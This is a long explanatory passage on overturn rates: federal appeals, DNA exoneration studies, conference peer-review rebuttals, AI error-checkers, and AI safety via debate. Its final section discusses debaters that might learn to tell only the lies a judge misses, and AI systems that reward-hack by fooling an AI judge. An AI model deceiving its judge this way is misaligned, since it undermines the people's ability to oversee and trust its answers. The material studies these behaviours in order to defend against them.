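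The opposing expert may also be biased. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score how dangerous certain offenders were. All received the same case files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. The law students in Spamann's experiment similarly drifted towards the side they were told to represent. When two experts disagree in court, the main reason may therefore be that different sides hired them.

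### How often federal appeals courts reverse

The official count of federal appeals is U.S. Courts' *Table B-5*, which covers the 12 regional appeals courts, known as circuits. These are the figures for the year to September 30, 2025:

| Type of appeal | Decided on the merits | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All appeals | 21,710 | 1,711 | 7.9% |
| Criminal | 6,962 | 521 | 7.5% |
| Criminal, without the D.C. Circuit | 6,786 | 368 | 5.4% |
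| Private civil suits, other than prisoners' petitions | 5,602 | 647 | 11.5% |
| Decisions of federal agencies | 2,454 | 152 | 6.2% |

These percentages depend on what counts as overturned. "Affirmed" includes appeals that a court affirmed in part and reversed in part, so a defendant who gets one of two convictions thrown out may be counted as having lost. Cases that a court sent back without reversing are in a separate column. Counting them as overturned would raise the rate for criminal appeals outside the D.C. Circuit from 5.4% to 7.0%.

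The reversal rate also depends on which appeals are counted. The denominator leaves out about 2,400 criminal appeals that ended on procedural grounds but includes 1,269 that courts dismissed. Dismissals were especially common in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where they made up 639 of 1,505 criminal decisions. Its reversal rate was 3.3% with dismissals included and 5.7% without them. The table also doesn't separate appeals over a conviction from appeals over a sentence, so a reversal doesn't necessarily concern guilt.

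### Why one court reversed 153 of 176 criminal appeals

The D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal trial court in Washington, reversed that court in 87% of the criminal appeals it decided that year. It handled 2.5% of the country's criminal appeals but produced 29% of the reversals. Two years earlier, in the year to September 2023, it reversed in 4 of 40 appeals, or 10%, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* for that period.

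The likely explanation is clemency for people involved in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump pardoned hundreds of people convicted of related offenses and shortened the sentences of others, as *United States v. Nordean* recounts. PBS's *DOJ moves to erase seditious conspiracy convictions of Oath Keepers, Proud Boys* says the clemency covered all of the more than 1,500 defendants. Their trials were in Washington, so any pending appeals were before the D.C. Circuit.

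The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Glenn Allen Brooks* (2025) shows what could happen to such an appeal. In March 2025, the court vacated the judgment against Brooks, a January 6 defendant, and told the trial court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. The one-page order doesn't mention the pardon, but the only precedent it cites is *United States v. Schaffer* (2001), in which the same court vacated a verdict because President Bill Clinton had pardoned the defendant before the case was over.

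The table fits this account. The court's 176 criminal decisions were 23 affirmances and 153 reversals, with no dismissals or remands. If the statisticians counted orders like the one for Brooks as decisions on the merits, they must have put them under "reversed". The table doesn't identify individual cases, so we don't know exactly how many reversals came from clemency, but very probably most of the 153 did. In a case like Brooks's, the appeals judges never decided whether the verdict was right.

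Clemency did not end every appeal connected with the attack. In *United States v. Wilson* (2025), the D.C. Circuit refused to release a man during his appeal because the pardon did not cover his offense, which investigators had happened to find while investigating January 6. A shortened sentence also leaves the conviction in place. In April 2026, the government asked the court to vacate the convictions of four men whose sentences had been shortened, including the lead defendant in *Nordean*. If the court agreed, those cases would appear in a later year's figures.

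Leaving out the D.C. Circuit gives a better picture of ordinary criminal appeals, but the other courts still differ widely. The Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, reversed 2.7%, while the First Circuit, in New England and Puerto Rico, reversed 16.8%.

### The court that reverses most of its cases

The US Supreme Court reversed the lower court in 938 of the 1,313 cases it decided from its 2007 term through its 2024 term, or 71%, and in 75% of cases in the 2024 term alone, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 - Present)*. The court chooses nearly all its cases, by a vote of at least four of the nine justices, and this selection is enough to explain most of the gap between its reversal rate and the circuits'. It receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and hears argument in about 80 cases. The 47 reversals in the 2024 term amounted to less than 1% of a typical year's petitions.

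State supreme courts that choose their cases can have similar reversal rates. The Texas Supreme Court reversed 72% of the cases it heard and decided in its 2024–2025 term (Ho, Kiernan and Frappier, 2025).

Lower courts may also learn what the higher court wants. Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* reports that Supreme Court justices found fault with circuit judges less often in the term that ended in mid-2026. Lawyers attributed this to circuit judges becoming better attuned to the court's conservative majority. If they are right, a falling reversal rate would mean that lower courts were getting better at predicting the justices, not necessarily at applying the law correctly.

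### Do judges change their minds after oral argument?

Appeals judges normally read both sides' written arguments before oral argument, so they may already have a tentative answer. In principle, a court could record each judge's view before and after oral argument and calculate an overturn rate from the difference. But U.S. Courts' *Table B-10* (2025) shows that in the year to September 2024, the federal circuits heard oral argument in only 5,407 of the 23,460 appeals they decided on the merits, or 23%. The table doesn't record whether any judges changed their votes.

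Two Eighth Circuit judges, Myron Bright and Richard Arnold, counted how often oral argument changed their minds and published the results in *Oral Argument? It May Be Crucial!* (1984). Argument changed Bright's mind in 31% of the cases and Arnold's in 17%.

Both figures are well above the rates at which circuits reverse trial courts. A tentative view is easier to abandon than a published decision, and courts tend to reserve argument for harder cases. But the figures are two judges' reports about themselves, and one is almost twice the other. We also can't tell from the counts whether the second opinion was better than the first, because a skilled advocate can talk a judge out of a correct answer.

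### Reversal rates for people later proved innocent

To learn whether appeals find wrong verdicts, researchers need cases in which the truth later came out. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) covers the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after conviction, from 1989 to April 2007. Almost all had been convicted of rape, murder or both, and only nine had pleaded guilty. Mistaken eyewitnesses had testified against 79% of them, and 16% had falsely confessed.

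Courts had issued written, reasoned decisions on appeals or later challenges by 133 of these people. Eighteen of them (14%) had won a reversal before DNA cleared them. Garrett counted only reversals that survived further appeal and led to an order for a new trial. The rate is well above the 1% to 2% that Garrett gives as usual for criminal review, which might suggest that judges sensed something was wrong.

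Garrett therefore built a comparison group. He excluded death penalty cases because they have exceptionally high reversal rates, leaving 121 of the 133 innocent people. For each person, he randomly picked a case from the same state with the same type of conviction and a reported decision in the same year, but no DNA test.

| Group | Cases | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, all cases | 133 | 18 | 14% |
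| Innocent, death penalty cases | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Innocent, other cases | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| Matched cases, no death penalty | 121 | 12 | 10% |

Courts reversed the convictions of innocent people about as often as they reversed similar convictions in general. The fair comparison is between reversal rates of 9% and 10%, and the difference is not statistically significant.

In the earlier formula, the 9% is an estimate of the detection rate d, and the 10% is an estimate of r for a mixture of right and wrong verdicts. That would put f at about 10% too, so a reversed case would be no more likely to involve an innocent person than a case drawn at random.

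A false overturn in this sense can still be legally correct, because appeals courts mostly decide whether the trial was lawful, and a guilty person can have an unlawful trial. Courts may have good reasons to reverse such a conviction, such as deterring police from beating suspects. The comparison measures only how well reversals separate the innocent from the guilty, which is one of several purposes of appeals.

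### How much weight the comparison can bear

Some people in the comparison group may have been innocent, but nobody knows how many. Garrett points out that half of the group's reversals involved problems with the factual evidence. Uncertainty about guilt alone doesn't improve the courts' record, because if d really is 9% and r is 10%, f must be higher than d, whatever share of the group was innocent.

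The more serious problem is that 9% may be much too low an estimate of d. As with the trial transcripts, the sample leaves out innocent people who went free without a DNA test, because it includes only those who had failed to clear their names by other means. Of the 18 who won reversals, 12 were convicted again by new juries, and DNA cleared the other six before their retrials.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose courts convict 1,000 people, 50 of them innocent. Appeals free 20 of the innocent for good. The other 30 later prove their innocence with DNA, including 3 who had earlier won a reversal that didn't last. Appeals also reverse the convictions of 77 of the 950 guilty people. A researcher who studied the DNA cases would find a reversal rate of 10% (3 of 30), the same as in a random sample of all the convictions (100 of 1,000). But the true d would be 46% (23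 of 50) and f would be 8% (77 of 950), so the researcher would miss that appeals were reversing the convictions of innocent people far more often than those of guilty people.

Garrett acknowledges this gap and calls the work a study of known failures. No one has counted the innocent people freed on appeal without DNA evidence, so the size of the bias is unknown.

Other differences between the groups make the result look worse for the courts. The innocent people pursued more rounds of review. Among those not facing execution, 31% sought state court review after their direct appeal, compared with 15% of the matched group, and 17% went on to the federal courts, compared with 9%. The innocent group also had more cases involving strangers, in which the attacker's identity was in dispute, while the matched group had more rape cases in which the victim knew the accused and consent was in dispute.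 Garrett expected these differences to give the innocent group a higher reversal rate, but they did not.

The samples are also small, with 121 cases in each group. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points lower for the innocent people to about 7 points higher, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to detect innocence.

There are some signs that appeals courts can recognize wrong verdicts. In about half of the 18 reversals, judges remarked that the prosecution's case was weak. Ronald Cotton won a new trial because the first court had barred evidence that the victim of a similar attack had identified someone else. North Carolina's supreme court observed that this evidence pointed to a different man. Cotton was innocent, but a second jury also convicted him.

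The comparison shows that a reversal rate several times the usual one was normal for serious rape and murder cases that went to trial, so the high rate by itself isn't evidence that judges were noticing wrong verdicts. Appeals may still identify some innocent people.

### When a court finds an error and keeps the verdict

An appeals court can find an error at trial and still uphold the conviction. Under the harmless-error rule, a conviction stands despite a violation of the defendant's constitutional rights if the state proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation did not contribute to the verdict. The rule is meant to avoid retrials over trivial mistakes. Long trials are seldom free of mistakes, and retrying every case because of a trivial one would use up time and witnesses without changing many results.

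Judges tend to assess the harm from an error at trial by looking at the rest of the evidence. If an eyewitness confidently identified the defendant, a false claim about a hair may seem to have made little difference. But if the defendant is innocent, the eyewitness was also wrong, and the court is using one error to excuse another. The Supreme Court has warned judges to ask how the error affected the jury rather than whether the other evidence proves guilt, but the two questions are easy to confuse.

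Courts made harmless-error rulings in the cases of 32% of the 133 innocent people, compared with 26% of the matched group. For 16% of the innocent people and 11% of the matched group, a court agreed that a claim had merit but rejected it because the error was harmless. Judges described the evidence of guilt as "overwhelming" for 10% of the innocent people and 8% of the matched group. These gaps are small, and the innocent people brought more claims, which gave courts more chances to make such rulings. Still, judges who could reliably recognize weak cases should have found errors harmless less often when the defendant was innocent.

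The innocent people who won reversals needed an error that judges could not dismiss in this way. A rule that bases relief on how strong the prosecution's case looks will help innocent defendants when the case against them looks weak. It does little for a defendant who faced several convincing but mistaken witnesses, or who gave a detailed false confession.

### Why appeals courts seldom reconsider the facts

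Appeals courts normally work from the written record of the trial instead of hearing witnesses again, and they leave most judgments about credibility to the jury. A defendant can argue that the evidence was too weak to support a conviction, but under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979) the court must view that evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution. It can overturn the verdict only if no rational juror could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Sixty of the 133 innocent people made this argument, and one won a lasting reversal with it.

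More specific attacks on the evidence did no better. None of the 29 people who challenged an eyewitness identification as the product of suggestion succeeded, and neither did any of the 16 who challenged a confession as coerced. Earl Washington, who had an intellectual disability, falsely confessed to a rape and murder in Virginia and was sentenced to death. A federal appeals court stressed that he had supplied details of the crime "without prompting". An innocent man could not have known those details unless someone told him, and a civil jury later found that a police investigator had fabricated the confession.

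Prisoners with new evidence of innocence face separate obstacles. Many states set short deadlines for presenting it, and Virginia generally allowed only 21 days after trial when Garrett wrote. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that truly persuasive evidence of innocence might bar an execution, but did not decide that such a right exists. Sixteen of the innocent people asked state courts for a new trial based on newly discovered evidence, and five argued that the Constitution entitled them to release because they were innocent. All lost before they obtained the DNA results that cleared them. Many had little new evidence to offer at that stage, so some of the judges may have ruled reasonably on the evidence they had.

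But even DNA evidence did not always persuade a court. Larry Holdren's early DNA tests contradicted the hair testimony from his trial, but a federal appeals court called the discrepancy harmless at most. Courts refused relief to at least 12 of the 200 people after DNA results had excluded them. State executives cleared 41 of the 200 by pardon, often because no court was available to hear their cases.

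## Do peer reviewers change their minds when authors answer back?

A researcher who contests a review of a paper usually has to persuade the same reviewer, whereas a defendant's appeal goes to different judges.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can follow the process. Three to five reviewers typically comment on each paper and score it. In 2024 and 2025 the possible scores were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, with 5 just below the standard for acceptance and 6 just above it. The authors then post a rebuttal, which might clear up a misunderstanding or report a new experiment. Reviewers can respond, read one another's reviews and change their scores. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, then weigh the scores and discussion and decide whether to accept the paper.

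In peer review, the reviewer's score is the first judgment and the author challenges it. Authors don't argue that a score is too high, so an overgenerous score comes down only if the reviewer has second thoughts or a colleague raises a problem. Some authors give up, like losing parties who don't appeal. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that authors withdrew 25% of the papers reviewed for ICLR 2025, including 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth.

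### How often scores change

Most reviewers keep their original scores. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after rebuttal at two ICLR conferences. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) did the same for the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

| Conference | Reviews | Score raised | Score lowered | Score unchanged |
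|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 6.3% | 6.4% | 87.3% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 81.3% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 23.1% | 1.4% | 75.5% |

At ACL, scores were as likely to fall as to rise, while at ICLR nearly all changes were increases. The conferences differ in too many ways for us to tell why from this comparison. The ICLR figures also include withdrawn papers. Among papers that stayed in until the decision in 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers raised 30% of scores.

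At ICLR, the most common score change was from 5 to 6, followed by 6 to 8 and 3 to 5. Rebuttals therefore seem to matter most for borderline papers, where a small change can affect the outcome.

### What moves a score?

*Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (Louis, Vanleke and colleagues, 2026) compares reviewers' scores before and after the rebuttal for 73,000 reviewer-paper pairs at ICLR 2024 and 2025. The researchers removed the scores from the reviews and had a language model estimate them from the text. Reviewers later raised their score in 31.9% of cases where the estimate was higher than the actual score, and in 8.3% of cases where it was lower.

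Some reviewers who seem persuaded may therefore just be adjusting their scores to match opinions they had already written down. But a reviewer might also write a favorable review and give a low score because of one serious objection, which a good rebuttal could answer.

To see how much the exchange itself mattered, the researchers used a model to predict which scores would move. They measured its success by AUC (area under the curve). If we pick at random one review whose score moved and one whose score didn't, the AUC is the chance that the model rates the first as more likely to move. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

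In 6,705 cases where reviewer and author had engaged with each other, a model using information from the initial reviews predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.747. Adding features of the exchange raised the AUC to 0.804. Given 1,000 pairs of cases with different outcomes, the model would order about 747 correctly from the initial reviews alone, and about 804 with the exchange included. The exchange therefore improves the prediction, but much of the outcome was predictable before the authors replied.

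If almost any competent reply persuades a reviewer who is already wavering, rebuttals could cause many score increases and still add little to the prediction, so the gain of 0.057 doesn't measure the share of changes that rebuttals caused. In another result that Arbuzov and colleagues cite from the same study, reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when the author replied and 2.7% when the author didn't. That difference probably overstates the effect of replying, because authors are less likely to answer a review that looks hopeless. The features of the exchange that most reliably predicted score changes were mostly ways in which rebuttals fail.

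In the ACL data, the best predictor of a change in a reviewer's score was its distance from the other reviewers' average. The wording of the rebuttal improved the prediction a little, mainly for borderline papers, where specific and convincing replies were associated with higher scores. Gao and colleagues called the influence of the other reviewers "peer pressure" and concluded that reviewers have a bias towards conformity.

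After the computer scientist Nihar Shah questioned the term, Gao, Eger and colleagues explained in *Additional Notes* that it covered two kinds of influence. A reviewer might learn from a colleague's comments or might just want to agree with a colleague's score. Area chairs often encourage agreement by asking for discussion when scores are far apart. The ACL records don't distinguish between these influences, so the researchers suggested an experiment in which some reviewers see only the scores and others only the comments.

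The difference matters because a reviewer who learns of a missed flaw has a good reason to change a score, while one who copies a colleague's number may be copying a mistake. Even a reviewer who sees only the scores can reasonably move somewhat towards the average, because an unusual score is more likely to be wrong than one that several people share.

Seeing other reviewers' scores can be enough to change a reviewer's mind. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 47% of reviewers updated their scores after seeing scores from made-up reviewers. But the paper also cites a randomized trial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions.

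### Do reviewers cling to their first score?

Authors often complain that reviewers ignore good rebuttals. One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial number and adjust it too little. Liu and colleagues tested for this with 108 computer scientists, most of them PhD students, who each reviewed the same fake paper.

Half of the participants saw an animated graph with a strong result. The others saw the graph frozen on its first frame, which made the result look much weaker. After the second group scored the paper, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their scores. If their first scores did not anchor them, their revised scores should match those of the group that saw the full animation from the start.

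| Average score | First score, frozen graph | Revised score | Score from group that saw the full graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Quality of the evaluation (1–4) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The revised scores were not significantly lower, so the experiment found no evidence of anchoring. However, the researchers could have missed a modest effect because scores varied more than expected.

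The setting also made it unusually easy to change a score. The web page was at fault, so participants had no mistake of their own to admit, and no colleagues were watching. In a real rebuttal, a reviewer may have to admit to misreading the paper. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much a first score influences later ones than about how reluctant people are to concede a point.

Only 15 of the 54 people who saw the correction changed their overall score, even though the paper's main result had become much stronger. A low rate of change therefore does not by itself show that reviewers are stubborn.

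### From scores to decisions

A higher score often doesn't change the outcome. ICLR did not accept 42% of the papers whose average score rose in 2024, or 44% in 2025. Places are limited, so a paper has to rank above others to get in.

Kargaran and colleagues ranked the papers by average score before and after rebuttal. Nearly 20% of those in the top 30% before rebuttal fell out of it afterward. ICLR accepts roughly 30% of papers, so the researchers estimate that rebuttals influence about one in five top papers. Their estimate uses rank as a stand-in for acceptance and counts every score change during the rebuttal period, whatever the cause.

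Earlier studies of actual decisions found smaller effects. *The effect of rebuttals* covers CHI 2020, a large conference on human–computer interaction, where authors wrote 2,275 rebuttals totaling about 1.8 million words. Their papers' average score rose from 2.63 to 2.79 out of 5. Only 11 papers started below 2.5 and were accepted after their scores rose. The program chairs wondered whether this result justified so much writing.

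Communications of the ACM's *Rebutting Rebuttals* estimates that about 1% of submissions at ACL 2018 and 3.7% at CHI 2020 were accepted but would probably have been rejected without a rebuttal. These figures look much smaller than one in five partly because they are shares of all submissions instead of the top papers. They come to about 4% of accepted papers at ACL and 15% at CHI.

The method may also miss some successful rebuttals. It counts a rebuttal as effective only if at least one reviewer's score moved further from the original average, because movement towards the average could just be consensus-building. But if one reviewer misreads a paper and the authors correct the mistake, that reviewer's score will probably move towards the others, and the method would not count the rebuttal as effective unless another reviewer's score moved away from the average.

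The link between raised scores and acceptance is also hard to interpret. At ACL, 50% of papers with at least one raised score were accepted, compared with 23% of those with no change. Gao and colleagues concluded that score changes had a large effect on decisions. The analysis in Communications of the ACM disputes this, because reviewers often change scores to match the decision they already expect. The same problem affects ICLR's 2025 records. When one reviewer's score was well below the others, the paper was accepted 53% of the time if that reviewer raised the score and 19% if not, but Arbuzov and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came before the decision.

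ICLR 2026 had to make its decisions without the scores revised during discussion. After a security incident, the organizers restored reviews and scores to their state before discussion and changed how area chairs made decisions. ICLR (2026) reported that reviewers' opinions were related to acceptance overall much as in earlier years, but this doesn't show whether the same papers would have been accepted with the revised scores.

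### Why more agreement may not mean better judgments

Reviewers of the same paper agree more after a rebuttal. Kargaran and colleagues found that the average gap between reviewers' scores shrank by 9% to 10%. The gap shrank by 41% to 48% for papers that ICLR chose for talks, but by only 6% to 7% for rejected papers.

This convergence came mainly from reviewers raising low scores. In 2025, reviewers whose scores were more than 2.5 points below their colleagues' raised them about half the time, while those whose scores were at least 2.5 points above lowered them only 5% of the time. Since authors argue only for their own papers, even reviewers who respond purely to good evidence would mostly raise their scores. We therefore can't tell from the direction of the changes whether reviewers were learning from the authors' replies or just giving in to them.

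Like the Dutch study of real forensic cases, these studies have no ground truth, because nobody knows what score each paper deserved. When a reviewer raises a 5 to a 6, the record doesn't show whether the change made the score more accurate or less.

Conferences can get some independent evidence by sending the same papers to two committees that work separately. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021. Both times, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, the second committee accepted only about half of the papers that the first one did. Two committees choosing at random would overlap less, by about 15% to 25%, because that is the share of papers that leading computer science conferences accept.

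The 2021 experiment also recorded scores before and after discussion for 882 papers. The correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only slightly, from 0.575 to 0.586. If rebuttals had given both committees a clearer view of each paper's merits, we would expect their scores to move closer together. However, some authors put more effort into the rebuttal they thought more likely to succeed, which may have pushed the two committees' scores apart.

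Arbuzov and colleagues then used a simulation to test whether agreement could rise while selection got worse. They generated papers of known quality, defined as what independent reviewers' judgments would have in common, and gave each paper imperfect scores like those at ICLR. They then changed the scores in the same pattern as real reviewers had. Each change depended only on the original score and its distance from the paper's other scores, so it added no new information about the paper.

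For 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same simulated paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26. But the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. About a third of the papers that gained a place belonged in the top 32%, compared with half of those that lost theirs.

A low score from an independent reviewer is some evidence that a paper is weak. If the reviewer raises the score only because the others gave higher ones, the average no longer reflects that evidence. The paper can then rank above one that all the reviewers moderately liked from the start.

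The simulation doesn't show that real rebuttals make selection worse. Real reviewers can learn from what authors tell them, and their agreement rose further than in the simulation, to 0.33. The extra agreement could come from reviewers accepting the same good argument or from more conformity than the simulation assumed. Two committees could agree perfectly and still share a mistaken preference or overlook the same error.

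### Do reviewers notice errors in the first place?

To create ground truth, researchers can plant errors in a manuscript and see how many the reviewers report. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes three trials of this kind with human reviewers:

| Reviewers | Errors planted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|
| 221 | 8 | 25% |
| 203 | 10 major | About a third |
| 522 | 9 major | 29% |

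In the first trial, 16% of reviewers found none of the errors. In the second, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the third, short training produced only modest improvements.

A paper normally has several reviewers, who together should catch more errors than one would alone. If three reviewers worked independently and each had a 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 64% of the errors. Real panels probably find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. These percentages don't measure how often wrong decisions are corrected.

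A rebuttal can correct an unfair criticism, but it is unlikely to expose the many errors that reviewers miss. Authors reply to the objections raised and have little reason to mention other flaws.

### Can AI checkers find what reviewers miss?

AI systems can find many planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included faulty equations, inconsistent numbers and misrepresented citations. The researchers tested 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical, which reads cited papers and checks calculations with software.

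Skepthical found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. The language model GPT-5.5, working alone with detailed instructions, found 61% and 81%. But with the same instructions, results from three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points. Two smaller models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3%. Citation errors in astrophysics were especially hard to catch, with Skepthical finding 47% and no other system finding more than 27%.

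The researchers also ran the systems on unaltered copies of the papers and checked whether the objections were valid. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematical objections were the main source of false positives.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best AI system tested found 71 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, because they caught different errors. The seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted necessary information instead of inserting a mistake. For example, no system pointed out that one paper didn't say whether the researchers had registered their plans and reported all their measures.

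The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers to find those 71 errors. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right, and some may have pointed to real faults in the original papers. An editor would have to sort through about 51 comments per paper. Combining several systems finds more errors but also produces more comments to check.

These results can't be compared directly with the 25% to 33% of errors that human reviewers found, because the papers and errors were different. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones scientists make. Litvak notes that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so a system that finds 71% of planted errors may find a very different share of real ones. Both benchmarks tested models available by mid-2026, and newer models may do better.

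An AI reviewer can also report a problem without giving it much weight. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than 90% of the AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, compared with about 10% of reviews of the original papers that happened to quote such a value. Yet the five errors together lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Some reviewers may have repeated a number without realizing it was wrong.

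## Why might opposed AI arguments lead a judge to the truth?

Authors have no reason to point out errors that peer reviewers miss. AI debate adds an opponent that wins by finding such errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train systems whose answers people can't check directly.

### The 2018 proposal

The simplest version is a game with two AI debaters and a human judge:

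1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers can be the same, but the useful case is when they conflict.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The game is zero-sum, so a debater gains nothing by letting a weak argument pass.

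In one of the paper's examples, the judge asks where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no answer, Bali wins.

The debate followed one line of argument, so the judge never had to weigh everything that might favor either place. A debater that abandons its line, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, should lose. The judge needs to settle only the last point in dispute, which is good evidence about the whole question if both debaters have used their best arguments to get there.

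The judge also needs some facts that the debaters can't fake. Debaters can show the judge short passages from a document that is too long to read, but the passages must be genuine. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

### A false answer narrowed to one number

Counting primes shows how the narrowing works. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Suppose debater A says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 16.

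Debater A must split its total between the two halves of the range. Since the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Debater B points to that half, A splits its count in the same way, and so on.

| Range in dispute | A's count | True count | How A splits its count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
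| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules against A. If A had correctly said six, every later count could have been true, and B would have had nothing false to point to.

Sixteen numbers take four splits, and a million take about 20, so the judge's work grows much more slowly than the size of the question. Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With perfect debaters, a judge who can run only fast procedures can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes problems whose full solution may take exponentially many steps. They call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in the class.

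The same narrowing could work on software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI system that writes a large change to a program and another that looks for faults in it. The second system claims that a function returns a wrong value. The dispute then narrows to a single library call, and finally to which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

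### Why training might make systems honest

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater defending a false answer must keep the whole story consistent, while its opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Similarly, a second fingerprint examiner can rule out a false match by finding one clear discrepancy. But this is an empirical claim, and Irving and colleagues accept that it may not hold in every setting.

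If it does hold, it should affect what the systems learn. Here, a debater is honest if it defends a true answer and dishonest if it defends a false one. Suppose an honest debater wins a share w of its debates against a dishonest one, and two debaters of the same kind each win half the time.

| | Against an honest opponent | Against a dishonest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater wins | 50% | w |
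| Dishonest debater wins | 1 − w | 50% |

If w is above 50%, a debater wins more often by being honest than dishonest, whichever kind of opponent it faces. If w is 60%, for example, switching from dishonesty to honesty raises its chance of winning from 40% to 50% against an honest opponent and from 50% to 60% against a dishonest one. Honesty by both debaters is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. If w is below 50%, the same reasoning favors dishonesty.

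In this simple model, training can favor honesty even if the judge is wrong in 40% of debates between a true answer and a false one. But w, the share of these debates that the true answer wins, is an average across questions. A system that can recognize which kinds of lie usually succeed could learn to tell only those, so w needs to be above 50% for every kind of question the system can recognize. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, therefore propose assessing a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, which is the one training would favor.

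Training also isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. In the prime example, the judge ignores the half that B didn't dispute, which is safe only if B is good at spotting false counts. Early in training B may be bad at this, and then lying is rewarded. Irving and colleagues also mention that systems could learn to be honest, forget how to rebut lies, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy.

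Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small AI model that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when debaters chose them. With four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

A follow-up, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, added a harder comparison, consultancy, in which one adviser chooses the pixels. When the judge stayed the same and the advisers became more capable, accuracy fell under consultancy but held steady under debate. However, debate barely beat a judge that combined its answers from several random sets of pixels. The opponent seemed to help mostly by limiting how far a debater could exploit the judge, rather than by narrowing the dispute as in the theorem. When the judges were trained too, debate was only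 about as effective as consultancy.

### Why successful training lowers the overturn rate

After training, people can stop holding debates and have the system answer questions directly, because the threat of exposure during training should have taught it to answer honestly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, gives some support for this on mathematics problems, where debate training made systems less likely to earn rewards by fooling an AI judge.

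Suppose a developer keeps holding some debates as a check, and a judge starts by accepting the system's first answer. If training has worked, few first answers are wrong, so the judge has few to overturn. An invented example with 1,000 answers compares this case with one in which the judge rarely changes their mind.

| | Before training | After successful training | No training, stubborn judge |
|---|---|---|---|
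| Wrong first answers | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong answers put right | 160 | 8 | 10 |
| Correct answers made wrong | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Overturn rate | 16.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
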